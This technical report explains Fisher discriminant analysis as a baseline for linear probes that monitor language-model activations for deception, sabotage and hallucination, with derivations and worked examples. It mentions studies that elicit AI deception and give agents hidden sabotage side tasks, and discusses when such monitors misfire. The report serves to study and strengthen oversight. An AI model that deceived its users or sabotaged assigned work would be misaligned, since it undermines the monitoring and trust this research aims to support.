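# Fisher discriminant analysis as a baseline for linear probes of language model activations

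## Probing a language model's activations with few labels

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a language model from its activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text it produces. Researchers fit probes to detect false statements, harmful requests and, with less certainty, attempts to deceive the user. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls them a standard tool for monitoring models in real time. They are appealing mostly because they need little extra computation. The model computes the activations anyway, and the probe adds one weighted sum.

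Fisher discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936, is one way of choosing the weights in that sum. It needs only the average of each class and a description of how the examples scatter around those averages. It is hard to apply to language models because the vectors a probe works on have thousands of dimensions, while a researcher may have a hundred or fewer labelled examples of behaviours such as deception or sabotage. The rest of this report is about how well the method works in those conditions and how it compares with simpler and more elaborate probes.

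### From a text to a score

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each. The vector starts as the token's embedding, an entry in a lookup table. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its length, d, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones; most probing work uses models with d between 2,000 and 8,000.

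Their account also gives some reason to expect a weighted sum to work. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map, so whatever a later layer can use must be at least partly available to linear operations. The stream also has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, and the model's weight matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single dimension therefore need not mean anything on its own, so a probe uses a direction that runs across many dimensions.

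Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, or its average over several tokens. The experimenter chooses both the layer and the token. Layers near the middle usually work well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B before seeing any results, and a later sweep over ten depths showed almost no gain from using a different layer. But the best layer varies between models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found it at layers 14, 16 and 18 in three models of about the same size.

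Many researchers probe the last token's vector. In these models a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the punctuation mark that ends a statement. They chose it based on evidence that copying vectors from the end of a true statement into the model's run on a false one shifted the model's preference between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE".

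Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead score every token in a chosen span and average the scores, which for a linear probe gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Their training examples for deception open with an instruction that the assistant is "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe with access to those tokens could learn the word instead of the behaviour. So they keep only the assistant's reply, which in the pair they print is 7 tokens out of 56.

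Once the activation x is in hand, the probe multiplies each of its d numbers by a weight and adds up the products:

w'x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The result is the score. If it exceeds a threshold, the probe outputs yes. The list of weights w is also a direction in the activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

### Two usual fits, and AUROC

The simplest way to get w is to use the mean difference δ, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe. It has no settings to tune, but it ignores how much activations vary within each class.

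The more common choice is logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a positive label as w'x plus a constant and numerically finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. When dimensions outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of weights typically fit the training labels perfectly, so practitioners add a penalty on the squared size of the weights (an L2 penalty) and must choose its strength. Bajwa and Poesio used a strength of 10, following an earlier deception study; Lee and colleagues set C, the inverse of the strength, to 0.001. Some studies report both fits on the same activations, as *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does for a probe of whether a model recognises deceptive responses.

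Such probes are hard to compare by accuracy, because accuracy depends on the threshold and the scores come on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio point out that their logistic scores, unlike their mean-difference scores, centre on zero. Most papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain for medical diagnosis in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*.

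Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 2.4, 1.1 and 0.3, and three honest replies the scores 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7. Of the nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, the deceptive reply scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding 10 to every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

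Small differences between high AUROCs matter more than they appear to. In Lee and colleagues' work, an increase from 0.941 to 0.954 meant 15 to 20% fewer false alarms at the threshold where the detector catches 90% of the positives. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, which makes such gains easier to see.

### Why labels are scarce

Some properties are easy to label. A table of cities and countries yields thousands of true and false statements. Examples of deception are harder to collect, partly because models rarely deceive unprompted. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had to elicit deception with deception games, with instructions or pressure to lie, and with long transcripts in which the assistant has already behaved badly. For sabotage, they gave an agent a hidden side task alongside its official one, then used a second language model to judge which of the two tasks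 each action served.

A class can have very few examples even when the raw data is easy to collect. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 trivia questions and looked for errors where the model's default answer was wrong but at least one of five random samples was right. They found 71 such errors in one model, 33 in another and 35 in the third.

Someone also has to decide how to label each example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks cases it can confidently label as strategic deception. One of their illustrations comes from a public honesty benchmark, where the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but added narration about the agent's posture and steady gaze. The benchmark's rules count this as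 a lie, though it could just as well be fiction writing. In another of their tests, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had changed what the model "believed", which would make its false statement an honest one. They use the word "believed" only so far as it helps predict behaviour.

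Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this by labelling a reply as a falsehood when it contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript, which anyone can check from the text. That gave them 163,016 transcripts with an estimated label error of 0.74%, and it is the best evidence against the claim that labels must be scarce. However, about three quarters of the collection consists of existing datasets with a follow-up question attached, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers describe the collection as largely artificial. It also leaves out lies that nobody can identify from the text, such as when two models deny the same hidden goal in the same words and only one is lying. Their best probes did generalize to that case, with an AUROC of up to 0.997, so many easy labels can sometimes replace a few hard ones. It is unknown how well this works for deception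 that nobody set up on purpose.

Labeled examples of one type of behavior may also not help a probe detect another type. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, because the best probes were chosen with hindsight. If it is even roughly right, a researcher with 300 examples of "deception" may have only 50 examples of each of six types.

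A probe fitted to one model does not apply directly to another, because the two models' activations differ in length and in axes. If a label depends only on the text, as with facts about cities, a researcher can run the old texts through the new model and keep the labels. But if it depends on what the model did or "believed", the researcher has to elicit and judge new responses. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers should check a scenario built for one model by hand before trusting it on another. Wu and Wei, who work on deployment, treat collecting new labels as a routine part of handling each new model or area of harm.

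The resulting datasets are often small. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception training pairs from 306 facts, and one of their test sets has 54 examples from 27 scenarios. Wu and Wei start their learning curves at 32 labels.

### The running example and the baseline

Suppose a model has width d = 4,096, as Llama-3.1-8B does, and we have 100 labelled examples per class, say 100 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones, for a total of n = 200. Later sections use the same example.

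Fisher's method uses the mean of the positive class, the mean of the negative class, and the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how the activations vary together inside a class. To estimate this matrix, one subtracts the class mean from each example and pools the differences from both classes. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) gives a practical reason for pooling, which is that a separate estimate for each class breaks down with only two examples per class.

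The covariance matrix has far more numbers to estimate than the means. Each mean has 4,096 numbers, estimated from 100 examples. The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of dimensions, and because it is symmetric, 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 of these entries are distinct. That is about ten times the 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers in the whole dataset. Fisher's 1936 example used four measurements of iris flowers, so the covariance matrix had ten distinct entries, and he had 50 flowers of each species.

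The method uses these quantities to compute the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. The next section derives this formula. Roughly, the Fisher direction is the mean difference with less weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Marks and Tegmark arrived at the same formula as a correction to their mass-mean probe, for use when the test data resemble the training data, and noted that it matches Fisher's.

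The formula is closed-form, so a fixed calculation gives the weights without a search. There is no learning rate, stopping rule or random seed, so two people with the same data get the same probe. At d = 4,096 the main step is solving one system of linear equations, which takes about 23 billion arithmetic operations, or well under a second on a current processor. Logistic regression is also fast. Lee and colleagues fitted and cross-validated it at every layer of a model, on 5,000 examples, in about 30 seconds. The speed of the closed form is most useful when someone wants to repeat the fit thousands of times, over layers and random subsets of the labels. The method does need one setting, for stabilising the covariance estimate, because 200 examples are too few to determine the estimate's 8.4 million numbers.

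Such a probe is mainly useful as a baseline that more elaborate probes have to beat. Lee and colleagues compared penalised logistic regression with twelve more complicated probes for detecting hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact), across three models and three datasets. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the twelve did better.

Fisher's method can also help identify which part of a classifier produces an improvement. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* studies a classifier with several parts, one of which corrects for within-class spread. The paper's baseline is discriminant analysis with a stabilised covariance, which makes only that correction. If the full classifier scores no higher than this baseline, its other parts have not improved the score.

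More elaborate probes are sometimes worth using. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes detected sabotage better with more training data and with more capacity, up to a small transformer that takes in many layers and tokens together. Their full training set had about 153,000 rows, more than 700 times the size of the running example.

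## Fisher's criterion and its closed-form solution

Fisher introduced his method in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936) to distinguish species of iris by the length and width of their sepals and petals. He combined these four measurements into a weighted sum. As Mardia recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023), Fisher asked which weights make the difference between the species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within species. He posed this question without assuming any distribution for the measurements, though later in the paper he assumed a normal distribution to calculate an error rate and to test a hypothesis about how the species are related.

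Fisher's criterion selects the weighted sum that maximizes the difference between the class means, measured in within-class standard deviations. The raw difference has no maximum, because doubling every weight doubles it. Petal length alone separates the means of *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor* by 2.8 cm, or 7.9 within-species standard deviations. The best weighted sum of all four measurements separates them by 10.2.

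### The criterion

The modern form of the question squares Fisher's ratio. Suppose the positive class has n₁ examples with mean m₁, the negative class has n₂ examples with mean m₂, and m is the mean of all n examples. The criterion is

J(w) = w'S_B w / w'S_W w

and it uses two matrices:

S_B = n₁(m₁ − m)(m₁ − m)' + n₂(m₂ − m)(m₂ − m)'

S_W = Σ (x − m_k)(x − m_k)', summed over all examples, where m_k is the mean of the class that x belongs to.

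S_B is the between-class scatter matrix and S_W is the within-class scatter matrix. Both consist of terms of the form vv', where v is a vector, and w'(vv')w equals (w'v)². So if each example is scored with w, w'S_W w is the sum of squared differences between the examples' scores and the average scores of their classes, and w'S_B w measures how far the two class averages lie from the overall average. The pooled within-class covariance S is S_W divided by n − 2, so replacing S_W with S multiplies J by a constant and leaves the best direction unchanged.

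### From an eigenproblem to one linear solve

To find the w that maximises J, set its gradient to zero. The quotient rule gives

S_B w (w'S_W w) − S_W w (w'S_B w) = 0,

and dividing by w'S_W w turns this into

S_B w = ρ S_W w, with ρ = J(w).

This is a generalised eigenproblem, whose solutions are the vectors that the two matrices map onto the same line. Textbooks usually write the eigenvalue as λ, but this report uses ρ because λ is the ridge strength. Since ρ equals the value of the criterion, the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest ρ.

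With two classes, nobody needs an eigenvalue routine. The overall mean lies on the line between the class means, so m₁ − m = (n₂/n)δ and m₂ − m = −(n₁/n)δ, where δ = m₁ − m₂ is the mean difference. Substituting these into the definition gives

S_B = (n₁n₂² / n² + n₂n₁² / n²) δδ' = (n₁n₂/n) δδ'.

Every column of δδ' is a multiple of δ, so S_B has rank one. Whatever w is, S_B w = (n₁n₂/n)(δ'w)δ points along δ. The eigenproblem then requires S_W w to point along δ as well, which means

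w ∝ S_W⁻¹δ.

*Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (Treder, 2018) proves the result in this form and gives the one nonzero eigenvalue, ρ = (n₁n₂/n) δ'S_W⁻¹δ. The other eigenvalues, 4,095 of the 4,096 in the running example, are zero because any direction at right angles to δ gives both classes the same average score. The proof assumes that S_W is invertible, which it isn't when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

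The eigenvalue ρ also gives the separation of the classes. Replacing S_W with (n − 2)S and rearranging shows that the estimated squared Fisher distance δ'S⁻¹δ equals ρ n(n − 2)/(n₁n₂). *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (Fisher, 1938) reports a ratio ρ of 26.335 for setosa and versicolor, with 50 flowers each. The squared distance is therefore 26.335 × 98/25 ≈ 103.2, and its square root is the 10.2 standard deviations given above.

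### Why a coordinate with no mean difference gets weight

Take two dimensions, with

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and δ = (1, 0).

Within each class, the two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first coordinate's mean differs between the classes. The mean-difference probe uses w = (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate and separates the class means by 1 standard deviation.

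The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] / 0.36, so the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means still differ by 1 along this direction. But the variance of the score is now

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.36,

so its standard deviation is 0.6 and the separation is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. If both classes are Gaussian, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

The second coordinate helps because it measures part of the noise in the first. If an example's second coordinate is 1 above its class average, its first coordinate is on average 0.8 above, for reasons unrelated to the label. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes that part of the noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simpler case, where the first coordinate is signal plus noise and the second is the noise alone. Weights of (1, −1) recover the signal exactly.

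Statisticians call such a coordinate a suppressor variable. Something similar could happen in a deception probe. Suppose longer replies, honest or deceptive, shift the activation along some direction and also change the coordinates that differ between the two classes. If both classes have the same average length, their means don't differ along the length direction, but subtracting the activation's component along it makes the score less noisy.

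For the iris data, the solution has weights of about −1 for sepal length, −5.9 for sepal width, 7.1 for petal length and 10.1 for petal width, with higher scores indicating versicolor rather than setosa. Sepal length has a negative weight even though versicolor's sepals are 0.93 cm longer on average. Within a species, flowers with long sepals tend to have long petals too (the correlation is about 0.64), so a given petal length is stronger evidence of versicolor when the sepals are short.

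One therefore cannot read a Fisher probe's weights as a list of which dimensions carry the property. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the two-dimensional problem with general noise, where the coordinates have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The formula then gives weights proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂), so the weight on the uninformative coordinate can be arbitrarily large if s₂ is small enough. More elaborate tools for explaining classifiers are also affected. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses popular ones on the same two-dimensional problem, and according to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), the weight on the suppressor (the uninformative coordinate) carries over into the importance they assign to it.

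The improvement also depends on the correlation staying the same. If new data had the same class means and variances but no correlation between the coordinates, the weights (1, −0.8) would give a score with variance 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 and a separation of 0.78, while the plain mean difference would still give a separation of 1.

### Whitening and changes of coordinates

Another way to get the Fisher direction is to change coordinates until the mean difference is the right answer. Whitening replaces each activation x with z = S^(−1/2)x, where S^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix that, applied twice, gives S⁻¹. In the new coordinates every direction has a within-class variance of 1 and no two coordinates correlate. The noise is then the same in all directions, so the best direction is simply the one along which the means differ most, namely the whitened mean difference S^(−1/2)δ. Scoring z with it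 gives

(S^(−1/2)δ)'(S^(−1/2)x) = δ'S⁻¹x,

which is the Fisher score. To express the direction in the original coordinates, one applies S^(−1/2) a second time.

In the two-dimensional example, the within-class noise has variance 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along the other diagonal, (1, −1). The mean difference (1, 0) has a component of 0.707 along each. Whitening divides these components by the standard deviations, 1.34 and 0.45, giving a vector (0.53, 1.58) whose length, 1.67, is the Fisher distance. Mapping back divides by the standard deviations again, giving 0.39 and 3.54. In the original coordinates this is (2.78, −2.22), or (1, −0.8) up to scale. So the Fisher direction is the mean difference with its component along each principal axis of the noise divided by the variance along that axis.

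There are many ways to whiten data, since rotating whitened data leaves it white. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* applies several of them to the two-dimensional suppressor problem to see whether they remove the weight on the suppressor. With the symmetric matrix above, the whitened mean difference is (1.49, −0.75), so the second coordinate still has a nonzero weight. If we instead keep the second coordinate as it is and replace the first with (x₁ − 0.8x₂)/0.6, the data is also white, but the suppressor's weight is zero. The choice between these whitenings changes the weights but not the score that the classifier gives each example.

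This holds for any invertible linear map A. If every activation x becomes Ax, then δ becomes Aδ and S becomes ASA'. The new Fisher direction is (ASA')⁻¹Aδ = (A')⁻¹S⁻¹δ, and the score of the transformed activation is

δ'S⁻¹A⁻¹Ax = δ'S⁻¹x,

exactly as before. In his 1938 paper Fisher pointed out the same invariance in two earlier statistics, Hotelling's test for a difference between two groups and Mahalanobis's distance between them. Apart from a scaling convention, Mahalanobis's distance is the square of the Fisher distance.

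The mean difference lacks this property. Its score after the map is δ'A'Ax, which is guaranteed to rank examples as before only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. Recording petal length in millimetres and the other measurements in centimetres would multiply petal length's entry in δ by ten and its contribution to the score by a hundred. For language models, scaling matters more than rotation. The residual stream has no preferred axes, but rotating it doesn't change how a mean-difference probe ranks examples. However, many models multiply each dimension by a learned factor before a layer uses it, and a mean-difference probe fitted after that multiplication will generally rank examples differently from one fitted before it. A Fisher probe will rank them the same way in both cases, as long as no factor is zero.

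Adding a ridge term λI removes part of the invariance. Rotating the axes leaves λI unchanged, but rescaling individual dimensions does not, so a regularised Fisher probe depends on the units.

### Least squares gives the same direction

One can also get the Fisher direction by assigning each class a number and predicting that number with ordinary linear regression, as Fisher proved in 1938. He coded positive examples as y = n₂/n and negative ones as y = −n₁/n, so that the codes average zero over all examples and differ by 1 between the classes.

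The proof needs the total scatter matrix, S_T = Σ(x − m)(x − m)'. For each example, x − m is the sum of x − m_k and m_k − m. When one multiplies this out and adds over a class, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero. What remains is

S_T = S_W + S_B = S_W + cδδ', with c = n₁n₂/n.

The least-squares weights satisfy the normal equations, S_T w = Σ(x − m)y. With Fisher's codes, the right-hand side is n₁(n₂/n)m₁ − n₂(n₁/n)m₂ = cδ. So

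(S_W + cδδ')w = cδ.

Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives S_W w = c(1 − δ'w)δ. Since c(1 − δ'w) is a scalar, w is a multiple of S_W⁻¹δ.

The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix plus a rank-one term, supplies the multiple. For an invertible symmetric matrix M,

(M + cδδ')⁻¹δ = M⁻¹δ / (1 + cδ'M⁻¹δ).

Setting M = S_W gives w = cS_W⁻¹δ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the eigenvalue from before. The factor c/(1 + ρ) is positive, so w points in the same direction as S_W⁻¹δ. The regression explains a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the variance in y, which is 96% for setosa and versicolor.

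Treder shows that other class codes, such as +1 and −1, change the intercept and the length of w but not its direction. Only the threshold needs care, because the regression's own threshold is generally not midway between the class means when the classes differ in size.

The proof for ridge regression is almost the same. Ridge regression adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the squared error and leaves the intercept free. The normal equations become (S_W + αI + cδδ')w = cδ, and the identity with M = S_W + αI gives

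w ∝ (S_W + αI)⁻¹δ.

This is the Fisher direction with a ridge term. Because S_W = (n − 2)S, a regression penalty of α corresponds to a ridge strength of λ = α/(n − 2) in (S + λI)⁻¹δ. With 200 examples, α = 198 gives λ = 1, so two papers could report very different numbers for the same probe if one gives α and the other λ.

Ridge regression on the labels gives the Fisher direction when λ is zero and approaches the direction of the mean difference δ as λ grows, because S + λI is then nearly λI. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) describes a similar family, in which ordinary least squares corresponds to Fisher's method and partial least squares, which finds directions of high covariance with the labels, corresponds to the mean difference. Choosing λ is a question of how to estimate the covariance.

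The equivalence also speeds up cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This normally requires a new fit for every split, but Treder derives the held-out errors from a single fit to all the data. The fitted values of a ridge regression are Hy, where y holds the labels and the matrix H depends only on the activations and the penalty. The held-out errors are (I − H_Te)⁻¹ times that fit's errors on the held-out examples, where H_Te is the block of H for those examples. The size of the matrix to invert therefore depends on the number of held-out examples instead of the number of dimensions. In simulations with two classes, this was up to 1,000 times faster, with the largest gains when features far outnumbered examples, as they do in probing. The same H can also be reused when the labels are shuffled to estimate what a probe would score by chance,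 since H doesn't depend on the labels.

### More than two classes

Fisher's method also extends to more than two classes, such as honest replies and six types of deceptive ones. With K classes, the definitions of S_W and S_B sum over all of them, and the eigenproblem S_B w = ρS_W w stays the same. S_B had rank one with two classes, but now its rank can be as high as K − 1. It is a sum of K terms, one for each class mean's deviation from the overall mean, and the rank can't reach K because those deviations, weighted by class size, add up to zero. The eigenproblem therefore has at most K − 1 directions with a nonzero eigenvalue (fewer if d is smaller than that), which is six for the seven classes here. The classifier projects a new example onto these directions and picks the class with the nearest mean.

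Fisher did not have this version for several classes in 1936, although his data covered three species. According to Mardia, he instead used a hypothesis from genetics, that the average for *Iris versicolor* lies between those of the other two species and is twice as far from *Iris setosa* as from *Iris virginica*. This fixed the comparison in advance, so he had only one direction to find. By 1938 he had the general number of directions, s − 1 for s populations. One direction is nearly enough for the irises. In Mardia's analysis, the first of the two possible directions alone puts 148 of the 150 flowers in the right species, though the same flowers were used to determine that direction.

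With three or more classes, the link to regression is weaker. Regressing on a column of zeros and ones for each class does not directly give the discriminant directions, because the numbers that code the classes now matter. One has to choose the codes along with the weights, which Treder does by solving a second, small K × K eigenproblem. *Hierarchical clustered multiclass discriminant analysis via cross-validation* (2021) proves that, with suitable codes, ridge regression gives directions parallel to the regularised discriminant ones. Zhang, Dai and colleagues derive a similar equivalence in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond* (2010). They add the ridge term to S_T instead of S_W, but the eigenvectors are the same because the two matrices differ only by S_B.

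Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use the largest eigenvalue to explain a puzzle about how language models represent numbers. They asked whether a linear probe could identify the last digit of each integer from 0 to 999 from its embedding, which is a ten-class problem. Each of these integers is a single token in their models. Earlier work had looked for periodic patterns in the embeddings. If embeddings tend to repeat every ten numbers, a Fourier transform along the number line shows a spike at period 10, and researchers had taken such spikes as a sign that a model had learned the structure.

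Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. All had the spikes. A probe on the transformer's embeddings identified the last digit with about 87% accuracy (85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect). A probe on an LSTM, a recurrent network, performed at chance. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B was about a hundred times smaller.

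Fourier power measures only S_B. The paper includes a proof that the total power at period 10 and its harmonics, divided by the number of embeddings, equals the sum of the diagonal entries of S_B (with S_B defined as an average). That sum measures how far apart the ten class means are and leaves out the variation within each class. In the paper's artificial example, each embedding is a single number equal to A times the last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. Changing B doesn't affect the distances between the class means, so the Fourier power at period 10 stays the same. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the ten digits form separate clusters and a linear classifier is almost perfect. If B is raised to 31, the classes interleave along the line and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy.

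In the real LSTM, the within-class variance was 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, reduced this ratio to 1,048. The probe's score for the last digit rose from chance to 39, still well below the transformer's.

Whether unevenness makes classes hard to separate depends on where their means differ. It hurts when the means differ mainly along the noisy directions, but in the two-dimensional example it allowed the Fisher direction to do better than the mean difference. Fu and colleagues' bounds on the largest eigenvalue are correspondingly far apart. With ten classes, the upper bound divided by the lower bound is nine times the unevenness ratio, or about 77,000 for the LSTM. The measured eigenvalue is therefore much better evidence of separability than the ratio. However,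 1,000 embeddings with 1,024 dimensions do not give an invertible S_W, so their theorem requires first projecting the embeddings onto at most 990 dimensions, and the eigenvalue can depend on the projection chosen. The probe scores do not have this problem, since they come from logistic regression on held-out numbers.

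## When the Fisher direction is optimal

The Fisher direction maximises the separation of the class means relative to the spread within the classes. People who deploy a probe care about its errors or its AUROC, and whether this direction also gives the fewest errors depends on the distribution of the activations. The guarantee that it does is strongest for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix.

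### The likelihood ratio of two Gaussian classes

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the true means of the positive and negative class, so that δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and let both classes have covariance Σ. The density of class k at an activation x is a constant times

exp(−½ (x − μ_k)'Σ⁻¹(x − μ_k)).

The constant depends only on Σ, so it drops out when we divide one density by the other. The logarithm of the quotient, called the log-likelihood ratio, is

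ℓ(x) = ½ (x − μ₀)'Σ⁻¹(x − μ₀) − ½ (x − μ₁)'Σ⁻¹(x − μ₁).

Multiplying this out produces ½ x'Σ⁻¹x twice, once with each sign, so the quadratic terms cancel. The rest is linear in x:

ℓ(x) = δ'Σ⁻¹x − ½ δ'Σ⁻¹(μ₁ + μ₀).

The weights are Σ⁻¹δ, the Fisher direction. The second term is the score of the point halfway between the two means, and is the threshold when both classes are equally common.

Lee and Wang's *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* also gives the rule for unequal classes. If a fraction π of the cases are positive, the rule adds log(π/(1 − π)) to ℓ(x) and classifies a case as positive when the total is above zero. This changes the threshold but not the direction. If 1% of replies are deceptive, the added term is −4.6, so ℓ(x) must exceed 4.6 instead of 0 before "deceptive" becomes the likelier answer.

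Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, at any given false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio detects at least as many positives as any other rule. Under this model, then, no other score, however complicated, has a higher ROC curve at any point, so none has a higher AUROC.

### Error rate and AUROC

Along w = Σ⁻¹δ, the class means differ by w'δ = Δ², and the variance within each class is w'Σw = Δ² as well. So ℓ(x) is Gaussian with standard deviation Δ, around a mean of Δ²/2 for positives and −Δ²/2 for negatives. With balanced classes and a threshold of zero, the error rate is

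Φ(−Δ/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For AUROC, take a random positive and a random negative example. The difference between their scores has mean Δ² and variance 2Δ², so the positive example scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2).

| Fisher distance Δ | Lowest possible error, balanced classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.760 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.921 |
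| 3 | 6.7% | 0.983 |

The formulas also convert a reported AUROC into Δ and an error rate. Lee, Seo and Lim's logistic probes for hallucinations had an average AUROC of 0.952. Under the Gaussian model, this corresponds to Δ ≈ 2.35 and an error rate of 12% at the best threshold, which is higher than a reader might expect from the AUROC.

Class balance changes the error rate but not the AUROC. With Δ = 2 and nine positives for every negative, Lee and Wang's version of the formula gives an error of 7.0%, less than half the error with balanced classes. But always predicting the positive class would give an error of only 10%.

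### What each guarantee requires

The Fisher direction has the highest ratio of separation to spread. This ratio depends only on the means and covariances, so Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove the result in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* without assuming any particular distribution. However, a probe with a high ratio can still make many errors.

In a contrived example, the Fisher direction does much worse than another linear probe. Suppose the first coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1 and class means of ±0.5. The second is exactly +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, except that in 1% of examples a glitch adds or subtracts 100. A threshold at zero on the second coordinate is wrong in 0.5% of cases. But the glitches raise that coordinate's variance to 100, so its class means are 0.2 standard deviations apart. Fisher's formula therefore gives weights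 of (1, 0.02), and the resulting probe is wrong about 30% of the time.

The Fisher direction has the highest AUROC among linear scores when those scores are Gaussian within each class. AUROC along a direction w is then Φ(s/√2), where s is the separation of the means along w in standard deviations, so the direction with the highest ratio also has the highest AUROC. Ying and colleagues assume Gaussian scores only for the directions whose AUROC they calculate, which is much weaker than assuming Gaussian activations. This argument covers every linear score only if the scores are Gaussian in every direction, which is equivalent to Gaussian activations. The Fisher direction is still optimal with heavy tails if they have the same shape in all directions. The glitches above cause problems because they affect one coordinate and not the other.

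For the Fisher direction to beat nonlinear scores as well, the classes must be Gaussian with equal covariances. According to *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), Su and Liu showed in 1993 that if the classes are Gaussian and one covariance is a multiple of the other, the Fisher direction is the best linear score at every false-alarm rate. A nonlinear score can still do better in that case.

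### Unequal covariances

Suppose the classes are Gaussian with different covariances, Σ₁ for positives and Σ₀ for negatives. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one now has variance w'Σ₁w + w'Σ₀w, so

AUROC = Φ( w'δ / √(w'(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w) ).

This is Fisher's ratio with Σ₀ + Σ₁ in place of Σ, so the same algebra gives (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹δ as the best linear direction for AUROC.

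With equal numbers of training examples, the pooled estimate S approximates half of Σ₀ + Σ₁, and the usual formula needs no change. But with 20 deceptive replies and 180 honest ones, S consists of about 90% honest covariance. For example, if δ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4 in the negative class and 4 and 1 in the positive class, the best direction is (1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.74. A 90:10 pooling gives a direction near (1, 0.35) and an AUROC of 0.72. Estimating the two covariances separately and adding them with equal weight avoids this loss, but the estimate from the smaller class is very noisy.

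The direction with the best AUROC can be a poor choice for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. In the same example, the first coordinate alone has an AUROC of only 0.67 but catches 25% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while (1, 1) catches 7.6%. Positives vary much more than negatives along the first coordinate, so most of the extreme scores belong to positives. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* notes that in general no linear score is best at all false-alarm rates, and cites methods for a fixed rate going back to Anderson and Bahadur in 1962.

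The likelihood ratio itself is no longer linear. Its quadratic terms do not cancel, and leave

½ x'(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x

in addition to a linear part. A quadratic rule can therefore use differences in spread, which are invisible to a linear one if the means coincide. Small differences could add up. If 4,096 independent dimensions each had 10% more variance in one class and the same mean in both, every linear score would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the sum of squares would reach 0.999. Real activations have strongly correlated dimensions, so the gain would be smaller.

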